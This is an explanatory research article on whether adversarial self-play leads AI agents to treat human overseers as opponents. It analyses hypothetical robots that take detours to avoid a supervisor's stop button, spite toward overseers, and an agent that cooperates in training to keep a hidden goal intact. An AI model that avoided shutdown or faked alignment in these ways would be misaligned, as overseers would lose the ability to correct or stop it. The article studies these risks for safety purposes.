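# Do agents trained by adversarial self-play come to model human overseers as opponents?

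## What is self-play, and what would it mean to treat an overseer as an opponent?

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play against, or with, current or past copies of itself. It has produced very strong programs for backgammon, Go, poker and several video games, and developers now apply it to language models. In most of the famous cases, one side can gain only what the other loses, so the agent trains against an opponent that benefits from its mistakes. Outside the game, the same agent may work under a human who watches it, corrects it and sometimes switches it off. Whether habits formed against opponents carry over to that human is an open question in AI safety. It is hard to answer partly because "treating someone as an opponent" can mean several different things.

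### How self-play works

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes the basic loop, where the agent observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that indicates how good or bad the action was. Often the reward arrives only at the end of a long game, and the agent has to work out which of its moves contributed to it.

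The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action for each observation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains no term for anyone else's aims, so training favours knowledge about other players only as far as it raises the agent's own total.

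Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used one neural network to choose moves for both sides, always picking the move with the best expected outcome for the side whose turn it was. It began with random play, and a later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that DeepMind's Go program learned only from games against itself and after three days beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Agents can also train against older copies of themselves. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's agents for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of their games against their latest version and 20% against older ones, because an agent that plays only its most recent self can forget how to beat other styles of play.

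The method looks much the same with language models. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of noughts and crosses, a small poker game and a negotiation game, with rewards that always summed to zero.

The term now covers much more than contests, though. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to single models that set and grade their own tasks, and to pairs of models that cooperate. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), one network writes programs, a second learns to predict their output, and the first earns reward when the second makes progress. Neither network loses when the other succeeds. Self-play therefore doesn't necessarily involve an opponent, and the worry about overseers concerns adversarial self-play, in which copies of an agent compete against each other.

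### Three kinds of game

Games differ in how much the players' interests align. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the reward of the player who chooses the row, and the second is the reward of the player who chooses the column.

In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards add up to zero whatever they do. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't.

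| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than any other, so they have nothing to negotiate about. An agent in such a game is right to treat everything the other player prefers as a threat.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle and each must swerve to its own left or right. They pass if both swerve left or both swerve right, and otherwise they block each other.

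| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Things can still go wrong, but only through a mismatch. Neither robot can gain from the other's failure.

Mixed-motive games lie between these two. *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of strategic tests for models that handle images and text, defines them as games whose rewards are neither identical nor zero-sum. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term to describe "the mixture of mutual dependence and conflict, of partnership and competition" (quoted in *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, 2020). The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with Zhang and colleagues' jail terms written as negative rewards.

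| | Lie | Confess |
|---|---|---|
| **Lie** | −2, −2 | −8, −1 |
| **Confess** | −1, −8 | −7, −7 |

Each prisoner saves a year by confessing, whatever the other does. Yet both do far better if both lie than if both confess.

Pure conflict is rare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that there are 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, if one looks only at how players rank the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The balance was different in research. Of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

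They also place the relation between a human and a machine on this scale. The two have purely common interests if the machine's preferences are what the human intends, and are more likely to have mixed interests if alignment is only partial. In either case, an agent that treated its supervisor as an opponent would be applying the first table where the second or third belongs. People make a similar error. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that human negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict.

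### Why an overseer is not just another player

An overseer is a human who watches an agent and may correct, override or stop it. The overseer is not a player in the game the agent trained on. An intervention is any act by the overseer that changes or stops what the agent does.

A player in a game has its own moves and reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) instead represents a supervisor by its effect on the agent's actions. The policy π selects an action, and a separate function, P(a | π, s), gives the probability that the agent actually carries out action a in state s. Without supervision, the agent carries out the actions its policy selects. With a supervisor, a robot's policy may select "forward" while its wheels stay still. An overseer can therefore change the agent's action itself, whereas an opponent in Go can only respond to a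 move after it is made.

A learning agent may be unable to detect this difference. Orseau and Armstrong argue in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that the problem arises because the agent experiences human interventions as part of the task, while its designers mean them to be external to it.

A game's designer can also include the overseer as a player. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it. The human decides based on whether the plan serves her, so her pressing the switch gives the robot information about whether it does. The robot's goal in this game is to benefit the human, which makes her its partner, so an overseer can be a player without being an opponent.

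Ordinary self-play does not include an overseer. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) stress in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that such agents never encounter humans during training, so even a human opponent is new to them. An overseer is even less familiar, because a board game against a copy of oneself normally has no third party who can stop it. The agent has no practised response to such a person, so whatever it does must come from what it learned about something else.

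### Four things "opponent" might mean

The literature has no settled definition of modelling an overseer as an opponent. The four-way division below is provisional, and most of its labels are not standard terms.

Suppose a robot trained by adversarial self-play now carries boxes in a warehouse. Its supervisor reaches for a stop button that works only at short range. The robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box and 0 if it is stopped, and a detour that keeps it out of range reduces its reward by 0.1. The robot takes the detour, and four quite different explanations fit that choice.

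The detour may come from hostile prediction, which is expecting the other party to do whatever is worst for the agent. In that case, the robot takes the detour because it predicts that the supervisor will press the button just before it reaches the loading bay, although she presses it only when someone is in the way. To test this, a researcher could try to read the robot's forecasts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover a given fact from a network's internal activity, and compare them with what the supervisor does. The comparison is most informative when a stop would help the robot, such as when there is spilled oil ahead, because a robot that expects the worst would predict that the supervisor won't press the button. The other three explanations don't involve that error.

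A robot can also predict the supervisor's behaviour correctly and still avoid her. In guarded play, an agent protects itself against the worst the other party could do, whatever it expects them to do. The robot takes the detour even though it correctly predicts that the supervisor will almost certainly leave the button alone. If the chance of a press is p, the direct route earns 1 − p on average and the detour earns 0.9, so an ordinarily cautious agent, which maximises its average reward, takes the detour only when p is above 0.1. A guarded agent compares the worst cases, 0 and 0.9, and takes the detour whenever p is above zero. (Game theorists call this minimax play.) Evidence of guarded play would be a detour that persists after p has fallen close to zero and the robot's forecast has fallen with it, but that ends once a stop no longer reduces the robot's reward.

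An agent in a two-player zero-sum game might predict that its opponent will make the move that hurts it most, or it might only guard against that move. These are hard to tell apart because a strong opponent's best move is also the agent's worst case, so both lead to the same choice. Counting the games an agent won therefore can't tell us which one it learned.

Macé and colleagues define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate others' preferences. The robot is spiteful if it takes the detour because its supervisor wants it to stay within range. We can test for this by reversing her preference, so that she wants the box to arrive. A spiteful robot would then stop in the aisle and give up its own reward, which it would have no reason to do under the other three explanations. Macé and colleagues distinguish spite from harming others for a purpose, such as deterring future bad treatment,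 so a fair test must ensure that the robot gains nothing later by obstructing her. They also write that good tests for spite still need to be developed.

The last explanation is interruption cost, the reward an agent loses when it is stopped, and it involves no hostility. The supervisor halts one trip in five, so the direct route has an expected reward of 0.8. The robot forecasts this accurately and takes the detour because its expected reward is 0.9. The robot should abandon the detour when stops fall to one trip in twenty and return to it when they rise again, whether a person or a faulty sensor causes them.

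In Orseau and Armstrong's own example of this kind, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down outdoors and it earns nothing. The average reward for fetching a box therefore drops to 0.5, which makes staying indoors more attractive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent needs no survival instinct to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve any objective once it is off. Langlois and Everitt found such avoidance in agents that had never faced a rival, but only with some learning algorithms; agents trained with others ignored the interventions. A robot's avoidance of the stop button is therefore weak evidence for hostile prediction, guarded play or spite until someone has ruled out lost reward as the explanation.

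### What a "yes" would require

For adversarial self-play to make an agent treat its overseer as an opponent, three things have to happen in sequence.

1. Training instils the trait. The agent must come out of its games with hostile prediction, guarded play or spite, and not merely with skill at the game.
2. The trait survives outside the game. It must still operate in a warehouse or an office, with no board, no score and no copy of the agent on the other side.
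3. The agent classes the overseer with the opponents. It could instead class her with partners, or with the weather and the other things that happen to interrupt work.

If any of the three steps fails, the answer is "no", and no known study follows one agent through all three. What an agent loses by being interrupted is not one of the steps, because an agent can face that loss without ever having met an opponent. It would support a "yes" only if the self-play agent avoided its supervisor more than a similar agent that would lose as much by being stopped but had trained without opponents.

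## What does zero-sum training lead an agent to expect and to want?

An agent can carry hostility from its games into other settings only if the games taught it to be hostile. Mathematicians showed long ago that a good player of a two-player zero-sum game needs to believe very little about its opponent. It is harder to determine what such a player comes to want, because several very different motives lead to exactly the same score.

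### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the central result in 1928. It covers games with two players, a finite number of moves for each, and rewards that always sum to zero. Players may randomise, so let x stand for the probabilities with which the first player chooses its moves, y for the second player's probabilities, and u(x, y) for the first player's average reward. The second player's average reward is then −u(x, y). The theorem states that

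max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

On the left, the first player announces its probabilities and the second player picks the reply that is worst for the first player. On the right, the second player announces first. Going first is a handicap for a player who doesn't randomise. In matching pennies, a player who announces "heads" loses every round, but one who announces an even chance of heads and tails breaks even on average against any reply. The number v is the value of the game, which is 0 for matching pennies.

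Let x* be a strategy that reaches the maximum on the left. By definition, u(x*, y) is at least v for every y. This guarantee holds against a champion, a beginner or a machine that picks moves at random, and anyone can calculate x* from the table of rewards without knowing who the opponent will be. The best possible opponent can hold the first player to v, while others may let it get more.

To see how one player's mistake helps the other, suppose the second player in matching pennies can also drop the coin, which forfeits the round. The table shows only the first player's reward.

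| | Heads | Tails | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A first player who chooses heads or tails with equal probability earns an average of 0 against either heads or tails and 1 against a dropped coin, so the player profits from the opponent's mistake without having foreseen it.

An agent can still gain by studying its opponent. If the second player shows heads 70% of the time, always showing heads earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round, while the even mix earns nothing. But an opponent who notices and switches to tails then wins every round. In self-play that extra 0.4 tends to disappear, since a copy that shows heads too often loses reward and training corrects it. An agent that has reached the equilibrium (the point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone) therefore plays guardedly without needing to predict the other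 player's moves. It could arrive at the same strategy by predicting a hostile opponent, but the theorem doesn't require that.

The usual training objective is average reward, though, and has no term for the worst case. Agents learn to guard against it because their opponents are learning too. If a policy leaves a gap, the copy it plays against learns to exploit it, and the agent's average reward falls towards its worst case. Its caution is an accurate response to the opponents it has met. If the agent keeps learning after it moves to a warehouse, working with harmless colleagues could in principle reduce that caution, but not if its developers have frozen the network.

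Self-play doesn't always get this far. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns only to beat its latest copy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back, without settling on the even mix that the theorem implies. Training against older copies, as OpenAI did for Dota 2, can dampen such cycles. The guarantee also no longer holds with a third player, because two players can combine against one.

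### When the human makes a mistake

Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why self-play agents could beat human experts at Go and Dota 2 without training against humans. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, and then the human does. The agent assumes that the human will make her best move, but in both trees she makes a worse one.

| | Agent's move | Human reply it expects | Reward it expects | Human's actual reply | Reward it gets |
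|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive game** | Right | Left | 3 | Right | 7 |
| **Common-payoff game** | Left | Right | 8 | Left | 1 |

In the competitive tree, the human is trying to minimize the agent's reward. The agent avoids the left branch because her best reply there would leave it with less than 3. It goes right, she makes a mistake, and the agent receives 7. The agent's model of her was wrong, but that did not reduce its reward.

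In the common-payoff tree, both players want the largest number. The agent goes left because they can reach 8 that way if the human also chooses correctly. But she chooses wrong, and both of them get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. Carroll and colleagues then tested this prediction with real people in a cooperative cooking game.

A self-play program can beat human champions at a zero-sum game without an accurate idea of human beings, so its victories are little evidence that it has one.

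The trees also show that expecting skill is different from expecting opposition. In both, the agent assumes that the human is skilled at getting what she wants, so she makes the move that hurts it in the competitive game and the move that helps it in the common-payoff game. An agent trained only against strong copies of itself might have learned that other players are skilled, or that they are against it. These beliefs give the same predictions within the game but different predictions about an overseer. If there is spilled oil ahead of the warehouse robot, a skilled supervisor who wants the box to arrive will press the stop button, and a robot that had learned only to expect skill would predict this. Only a robot that had learned to expect opposition would predict that she will let it skid. The first robot could still get into trouble by trusting her too much, if it counted on her to notice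 every patch of oil.

Guarded play can also lose reward outside zero-sum games. When the two robots meet head-on in the narrow aisle, a robot should swerve left or right with equal probability to maximize its worst-case expected reward. This earns it 0.5 on average whatever the other robot does. But if the other robot always swerves left, the cautious robot gets only half the reward it could have earned. Training on the aisle game would quickly correct this habit, but training on Go never would.

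### Different motives with the same score

The same problem arises with motives. Suppose an agent values its own reward plus w times the other player's reward. If w is 0, the agent is self-interested. If w is positive, it also values the other player's gains, and if w is negative, it values the other player's losses. At w = −1, it values a point lost by the other player as much as a point gained for itself, so it maximises its lead.

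In a zero-sum game the other player's reward is −u, so the total that the agent cares about is

u + w(−u) = (1 − w)u

For any w below 1, this is u multiplied by a positive number, so the best move stays the same. An agent that cares only about the other side's loss maximises −(−u), which is also u. All these agents choose the same moves and earn the same reward in every zero-sum game, so reward alone can't make one of these motives more common than another.

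Zero-sum training permits both extreme spite and an agent that cares half as much about its opponent as about itself. It rules out only agents that care about the opponent at least as much as they care about themselves. Contrary to popular belief, then, an agent can learn to win a zero-sum game without learning ill will. A clean record of playing to win also doesn't prove that a program is merely self-interested.

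To tell the motives apart, a researcher has to offer the agent a choice that no zero-sum game contains, such as one between an outcome where both players get 3 and an outcome where the agent gets 2 and the other player gets 0. The middle columns of the table show how much each agent values each outcome.

| What the agent values | 3 for itself, 3 for the other | 2 for itself, 0 for the other | Its choice |
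|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 3 | 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Its own reward plus half the other's | 4.5 | 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Its lead | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Only the other's loss | −3 | 0 | 2 and 0 |

The test misses mild spite. An agent with weight w values the outcomes at 3 + 3w and 2, so it gives up its own point to choose the harmful option only if w is below −1/3. A smaller sacrifice would make the test more sensitive. If the harmful option pays the agent 2.9 instead of 2, the agent will choose it whenever w is below −1/30.

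A further choice distinguishes an agent that wants to maximise its lead from one that wants only the other player's loss. The first option gives the agent 5 points and the other player 2, and the second gives the agent 1 and the other player 0. A lead-maximiser takes the first option because it leads by 3 instead of 1. A spiteful agent takes the second because the other player gets less. The difference matters for oversight because an agent can't lead someone who has no score. A warehouse supervisor isn't competing to deliver boxes, so a robot that wants to stay ahead of its rivals may have no reason to obstruct her. A spiteful robot would have a reason to obstruct her once it knew what she wanted.

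### Four routes to spite

If reward can't separate these motives, something else has to favour spite for an agent to develop it. Macé and colleagues describe four ways machine learning might produce spite, some of which fit self-play much better than others.

Spite can act as a commitment device by frightening others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or hold course. Suppose a driver who holds course against a swerver earns 5 and the swerver earns 0, while both earn 2 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If its rival holds course, a driver who cares only about its lead would rather crash, for a lead of 0, than swerve and fall 5 points behind. A self-interested rival who knows this will swerve, so the spiteful driver earns 5, the best reward in the game. Selection on reward would then favour the spiteful disposition, even though the driver isn't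 using spite as a calculated tactic. But Macé and colleagues note that in the economic models behind this argument, selection doesn't favour such preferences when other players can't observe them.

By the minimax theorem, an opponent who plays well in a strictly zero-sum game between two players can hold the agent to the game's value, v, whatever the agent has committed itself to. A threat therefore can't gain the agent more than v against such an opponent. Spite is useful as a threat only in mixed-motive games, where both sides can lose together.

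Spite can also arise as a direct proxy for reward, and Macé and colleagues point to zero-sum games in particular. Minimising the other player's reward always amounts to good play in such games, so an agent might adopt it as a goal. By the algebra above, maximising its own reward would work equally well. But selection can favour spite if developers keep the highest-scoring agent in a group, because harming the others then raises an agent's chance of coming top.

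The choice between (3, 3) and (2, 0), with the agent's own score listed first, shows the effect. If a developer keeps whichever of two agents scores higher, an agent that chooses (3, 3) ties and is kept half the time, while one that chooses (2, 0) is always kept. If the developer instead judges each agent by its own total, the spiteful choice loses because it scores 2 rather than 3. Macé and colleagues call this the difference between selection on relative and on absolute performance. Developers often rank agents against each other. In population-based training, which Carroll and colleagues used alongside ordinary self-play, the developer repeatedly replaces the worst-performing agents with altered copies of the best.

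Ranking makes no difference in a strict two-player zero-sum game, because an agent's lead is always twice its reward. It favours spite when developers rank agents on tasks in which both could do well. This pressure weakens in large groups. In a population of 100, an agent that gives up a point to hurt one rival loses a point relative to the other 98.

An agent might instead pick up spite from people. People often retaliate when it brings them no benefit, and an agent trained to imitate them or satisfy their preferences may infer that they value retaliation. This can't explain spite in a program like AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself. It could matter for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about revenge before any self-play begins.

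Finally, a tendency that was useful in training may generalise badly. Macé and colleagues suggest human vengefulness as a possible parallel. It may have evolved to deter attackers, yet people in economic experiments also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. They also give an example from game theory, in which agents learn to cooperate under a "grim trigger", a rule by which a single betrayal brings punishment for the rest of the game. If no agent betrays another during training, the punishment never happens, so nothing in training would soften it and the agents would keep the tendency to punish severely. An overseer's first intervention could set off that punishment only if the agent took it for a betrayal.

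Two of these four routes depend on mixed-motive games or human data, and the way developers rank agents strengthens the proxy route. Pure zero-sum self-play allows an agent to become spiteful but doesn't push it to.

### Whether early habits last

The motive an agent ends up with may depend on its training history. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities, which differ in path dependence, or how much the order of events in training shapes the agent's final goals.

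In the high path-dependence case, an agent picks up rough motives early in training because they happen to earn reward, and these motives later harden into a coherent goal. By then the agent understands its training well enough to see that it should earn high reward to reach the outside world with its goal intact. A desire to harm rivals, formed in early self-play, could therefore survive later training on cooperative tasks, because the agent would cooperate to preserve it. Developers could prevent this only if they could predict both which early motives a training process creates and what kind of goal those motives become. Macé and colleagues don't assume that either prediction is feasible.

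In the low path-dependence case, the history of training doesn't affect the result, which depends only on which behaviour scores best and on the network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. If developers keep only the top scorer in each group, a network that adopts the training objective directly might well become spiteful. With plain zero-sum rewards, every w below 1 scores equally well, so the outcome depends on the inductive biases. These may favour self-interest, because an agent can want the other player's loss only if it has some internal representation of what that player wants. Macé and colleagues expect such goals to be more likely when others' preferences are easy to observe. A Go program receives the board position and the final result, but no separate information about how its opponent feels about either.

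Some evidence suggests that early training has lasting effects. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* examines more than 100 training sequences and tests the resulting agents in over 250 environments unlike those they trained in. Goals that agents learned early could persist and influence the goals they acquired later, and conspicuous features of the training environments drove how agents behaved in new ones. If self-play follows the same pattern, a developer who starts with competition and adds cooperation later can't assume that the cooperative training will undo the effects of the competitive training. The conspicuous features of the game would also matter, and a fighting game in which the opponent visibly collapses seems more likely to produce spite than backgammon does.

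### Would the trait leave the game?

Even if an agent is spiteful when it plays a game, it might not be spiteful elsewhere. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the system's actions and gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they produce. Many of these patterns are active only in certain contexts. Go has a grid, alternating turns and a final count, and a pattern that depends on those cues would be inactive in a warehouse.

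The same essay gives a reason to doubt that motives stay so local. An agent in a new training environment has no habit suited to it, so training strengthens whatever broader motive already leads to the right actions. But this only continues if new environments keep arriving. With few reward functions, one narrow motive for each may be enough. The objection from cues is therefore strong for a program that has only played Go, since it has faced just one reward function. It is weaker for an agent trained on hundreds of different contests, where no particular board or scoreboard was always present.

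A dormant trait may still be unsafe. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an essay on training across changing environments, warns that an agent with separate policies for separate contexts can behave well throughout its evaluation and then behave very differently in another context. The warehouse robot might pass every test with its supervisor, then become guarded when someone installs a countdown clock.

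In TD-Gammon and many later systems, one network plays both sides, so whatever it wins in one seat it loses in the other. Such a network also seems unlikely to learn hostility toward a particular opponent, since it plays as that opponent half the time. This is weaker evidence against it learning a rule such as "reduce the reward of whoever sits opposite", which it can apply from either side. For that rule to extend to a supervisor, the network would still need some way to treat her as the opposing player, though she takes no turns and has no pieces.

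Or the agent may have no motive in the relevant sense. *Physics of RL*, an essay that builds a toy model of how habits of reasoning spread in training, points out that an agent can learn actions that earn high reward without ever representing the idea of reward. It could even memorise a table of good actions for each situation. A Go program might likewise have learned which moves win without wanting to win, let alone wanting its opponent to lose. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats talk of motives as a way to predict behaviour, without claiming that any part of the network corresponds to a motive. On that view, the question is only whether "it wants the other side to lose" predicts what the agent does in new situations, such as the choice between (3, 3) and (2, 0). There may be no way to pose that choice to a program that can only place stones on a grid.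 If so, calling the program spiteful predicts only how it plays Go.

### What spreads when training is varied

Most advanced systems now train on many tasks, so it matters which traits become more common as the variety grows. *Physics of RL* compares a general pattern of reasoning, which the agent could use in any environment, with a local skill that fits only one. In a single environment, the general pattern can become dominant if it gets more reward at the start and the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or if it starts behind but improves fast enough to overtake the local skill. When there are many environments, a pattern that transfers well improves in all of them at once, because practice in one carries over to the others. Enough variety can make such a pattern dominant even if it was very rare at the beginning.

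The essay's main example is reasoning about how to obtain reward, but it notes that the same argument applies to any pattern that helps in enough of the training. The argument relies on strong assumptions, for example that every attempt is one of two types and that getting better at one way of solving a task doesn't improve the other.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and checks it against real training runs. The framework is meant to give researchers a shared way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. They could use it, for example, to test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

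Strong spite is unlikely to spread through varied training. In a common-payoff game both players receive the same reward u, so an agent that puts weight w on the other player's reward has a total of (1 + w)u. If w is below −1, the agent tries to make both players do worse. If w = −1, the agent cares only about its lead and is indifferent between all outcomes, because neither player can get ahead. Either agent would earn less than a self-interested one, so training would select against it. Training on both zero-sum and common-payoff games therefore leaves only values of w between −1 and 1.

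Within that range, an agent's play in purely competitive and purely cooperative games still doesn't reveal its w. An agent with w = −0.5 plays both perfectly, yet it would give up one point to make someone else lose three. Only mixed-motive games, with choices like the one between (3, 3) and (2, 0), can select against it. Training on pure competition and pure teamwork leaves these games out, though most dealings between people and machines are likely to be mixed-motive.

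All this assumes that the agent has the same value of w in every game. An agent that can recognise which kind of game it is in could be spiteful in contests and generous in teams without losing anything. A variety of games then discourages spite only when the agent can't easily tell them apart.

Varied training should similarly confine guarded play to situations that resemble a contest, because playing that way halves the agent's reward in the aisle game. Attention to reward itself survives in all environments, since, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues, tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function. An agent that attends to reward might well avoid a stop button, but it would do so because being interrupted would reduce its reward.

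### Changing the training

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to make spite less likely. Developers could partly reward agents for benefiting others, select them on absolute performance, search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour there, or filter vengeful examples out of the data that agents imitate. They could also remove games like Chicken from training and replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities.

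Some of these remedies would probably do nothing on their own. Suppose a developer adds a share c of the other player's reward to the agent's own. In a zero-sum game, if the agent's reward is u, the other player's is −u, so the agent's new reward is u − cu, or (1 − c)u. For any c below 1, the best moves are the same as before. Switching from relative to absolute selection also changes nothing in a zero-sum game, because a lead of 2u and a reward of u rank every outcome the same way. Both remedies need games in which the players' rewards can rise together, so changing the games is the more basic remedy.

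Changing training to reduce spite may also make AI systems less capable, because competition against an improving copy is an unusually good source of ever harder practice. Macé and colleagues accept that developers would need evidence that the loss is small. They also see a risk that rivals might offer worse terms when bargaining with an AI system they know is free of spite. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may be unable to tell whether a system is spiteful. They judge reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm, but they aren't confident that it can be done in a system whose alignment has otherwise failed.

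They make one exception to the removal of zero-sum games, for safety methods that rely on rivalry. The best known is Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each earns reward by winning her verdict. A false claim is meant to lose because the other debater gains by exposing it, and removing the contest would remove that incentive. Debate also makes a human part of the game. She isn't the debater's opponent, but her verdict decides its reward, so the debater gets long practice in predicting and persuading a human.

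## Do agents trained this way form an internal model of the other player?

An opponent model (or partner model, if the players cooperate) is information inside an agent about another player's likely actions, abilities or aims. An agent can play a zero-sum game well without an opponent model, but it may learn one anyway. Guarded play doesn't require one, but hostile prediction and spite do.

Some researchers build a dedicated part of the network to predict the other player, while others train an ordinary network on reward alone and then examine its internals for a model of that player. The ordinary networks are closer to those in self-play programs like TD-Gammon, which have no dedicated part for predicting the opponent, but the purpose-built designs make it easier to see what a model of another player consists of.

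### Networks built to predict the other player

An agent whose opponent always plays the same way has no need to model it. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why. Suppose that in state s the opponent makes move o with probability π(o | s), and that the agent's action a then leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, o). Averaging over the opponent's moves gives

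P(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) P(s′ | s, a, o)

The opponent no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the agent can learn these probabilities as it would learn how a ball bounces. A separate model of the opponent helps only if opponents differ from one another or change their strategy.

He and colleagues designed their Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network, or DRON, for opponents that do change. It chooses an action in five steps.

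1. A state network reads the current position. In a simple football game on a 6-by-9 grid, this includes where both players are and who has the ball.
2. An opponent network reads a summary of the opponent's behaviour so far, such as how often it has approached the agent, its latest move and how often it has taken the ball.
3. Several "expert" networks each use the state to estimate every action's Q-value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action.
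4. The opponent network's output sets a weight for each expert, and the agent averages their estimates using these weights.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest average.

If one expert values a run at goal at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the agent values the run at 0.65. A simpler version has no experts and joins the outputs of the state and opponent networks before estimating the Q-values. In both versions, training adjusts the whole model, including the opponent network, to reduce errors in the predicted reward, so the opponent network learns whatever about the opponent helps to predict reward.

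The football opponent followed written rules, but before each game it chose at random whether to attack or defend. The table shows the average reward against each type.

| Agent | Attacking opponent | Defending opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against that type | 0.897 | 0.504 |
| No opponent network | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, simpler version | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON with experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

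The agent without an opponent network had settled on a compromise that lowered its reward against attackers, and DRON recovered most of that loss. He and colleagues also tried training the opponent network to predict the opponent's next action or its type. This helped the simpler version of DRON a little but didn't help the version with experts. They found a similar advantage for DRON in quiz bowl, a trivia contest where the first player to buzz gets to answer, using records of real people's games. DRON with experts averaged 1.29 points a question, compared with 0.95 for the agent without an opponent network. It learned to wait for more clues when a human had already buzzed and answered wrongly.

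Every opponent in these games was trying to win. The opponent network could learn to distinguish attackers from defenders, or early buzzers from late ones, but its training included no friendly players and so did not reward distinguishing friends from enemies.

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) have the agent use its own policy to model the other player, by estimating which goal would have made it act as that player did. The agent's network takes in the state, the agent's goal and its current guess at the other player's goal, and produces a probability for each action. When the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped, and adjusts its guess to make the observed move more probable. It then uses the new guess to choose its own next move.

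The agent could infer the other player's goal whether that player was a partner or a rival. In a cooperative game, two players collected coloured coins, and both gained from coins in either player's colour. In a competitive game, each player had to gather the ingredients for a recipe, but there were only enough for one of them to finish. Across the games, the agent correctly inferred the other player's goal about 60–80% of the time, and it won about 75–80% of recipe games against agents that didn't infer goals. An agent can use an accurate model of someone's goal to help or hinder them, so having such a model doesn't show that the agent is hostile.

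Agents that could predict the other player's moves also did not necessarily know that player's goals. In the coin game, two of the comparison agents correctly predicted the other player's next action about half the time, yet they collected as many coins that neither player wanted as coins their partner wanted.

The method assumes that the other player is like the agent, and Raileanu and colleagues leave cases where the two differ to future work. An overseer would differ greatly from the agent. A warehouse robot using this method could attribute to its supervisor only the goals it had been trained to pursue itself, so if she walked towards the stop button, it might infer that she was going to fetch a box.

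Other designs learn from labelled intentions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a dedicated network in the cooking game Overcooked to predict what a partner intends to do, such as pick up an onion, using labels from the game itself. The designer has to decide in advance which intentions to label, and could in principle include an intention to stop the agent.

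### Models that arise without a dedicated part

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, without rewarding them for predicting one another. The researchers then trained a linear probe, which computes only weighted sums of a network's internal signals, to predict the landmark where another agent would end up. The probe was right 50–70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes did worse on the agents' raw observations, so the networks had made the information more explicit than it was in their input.

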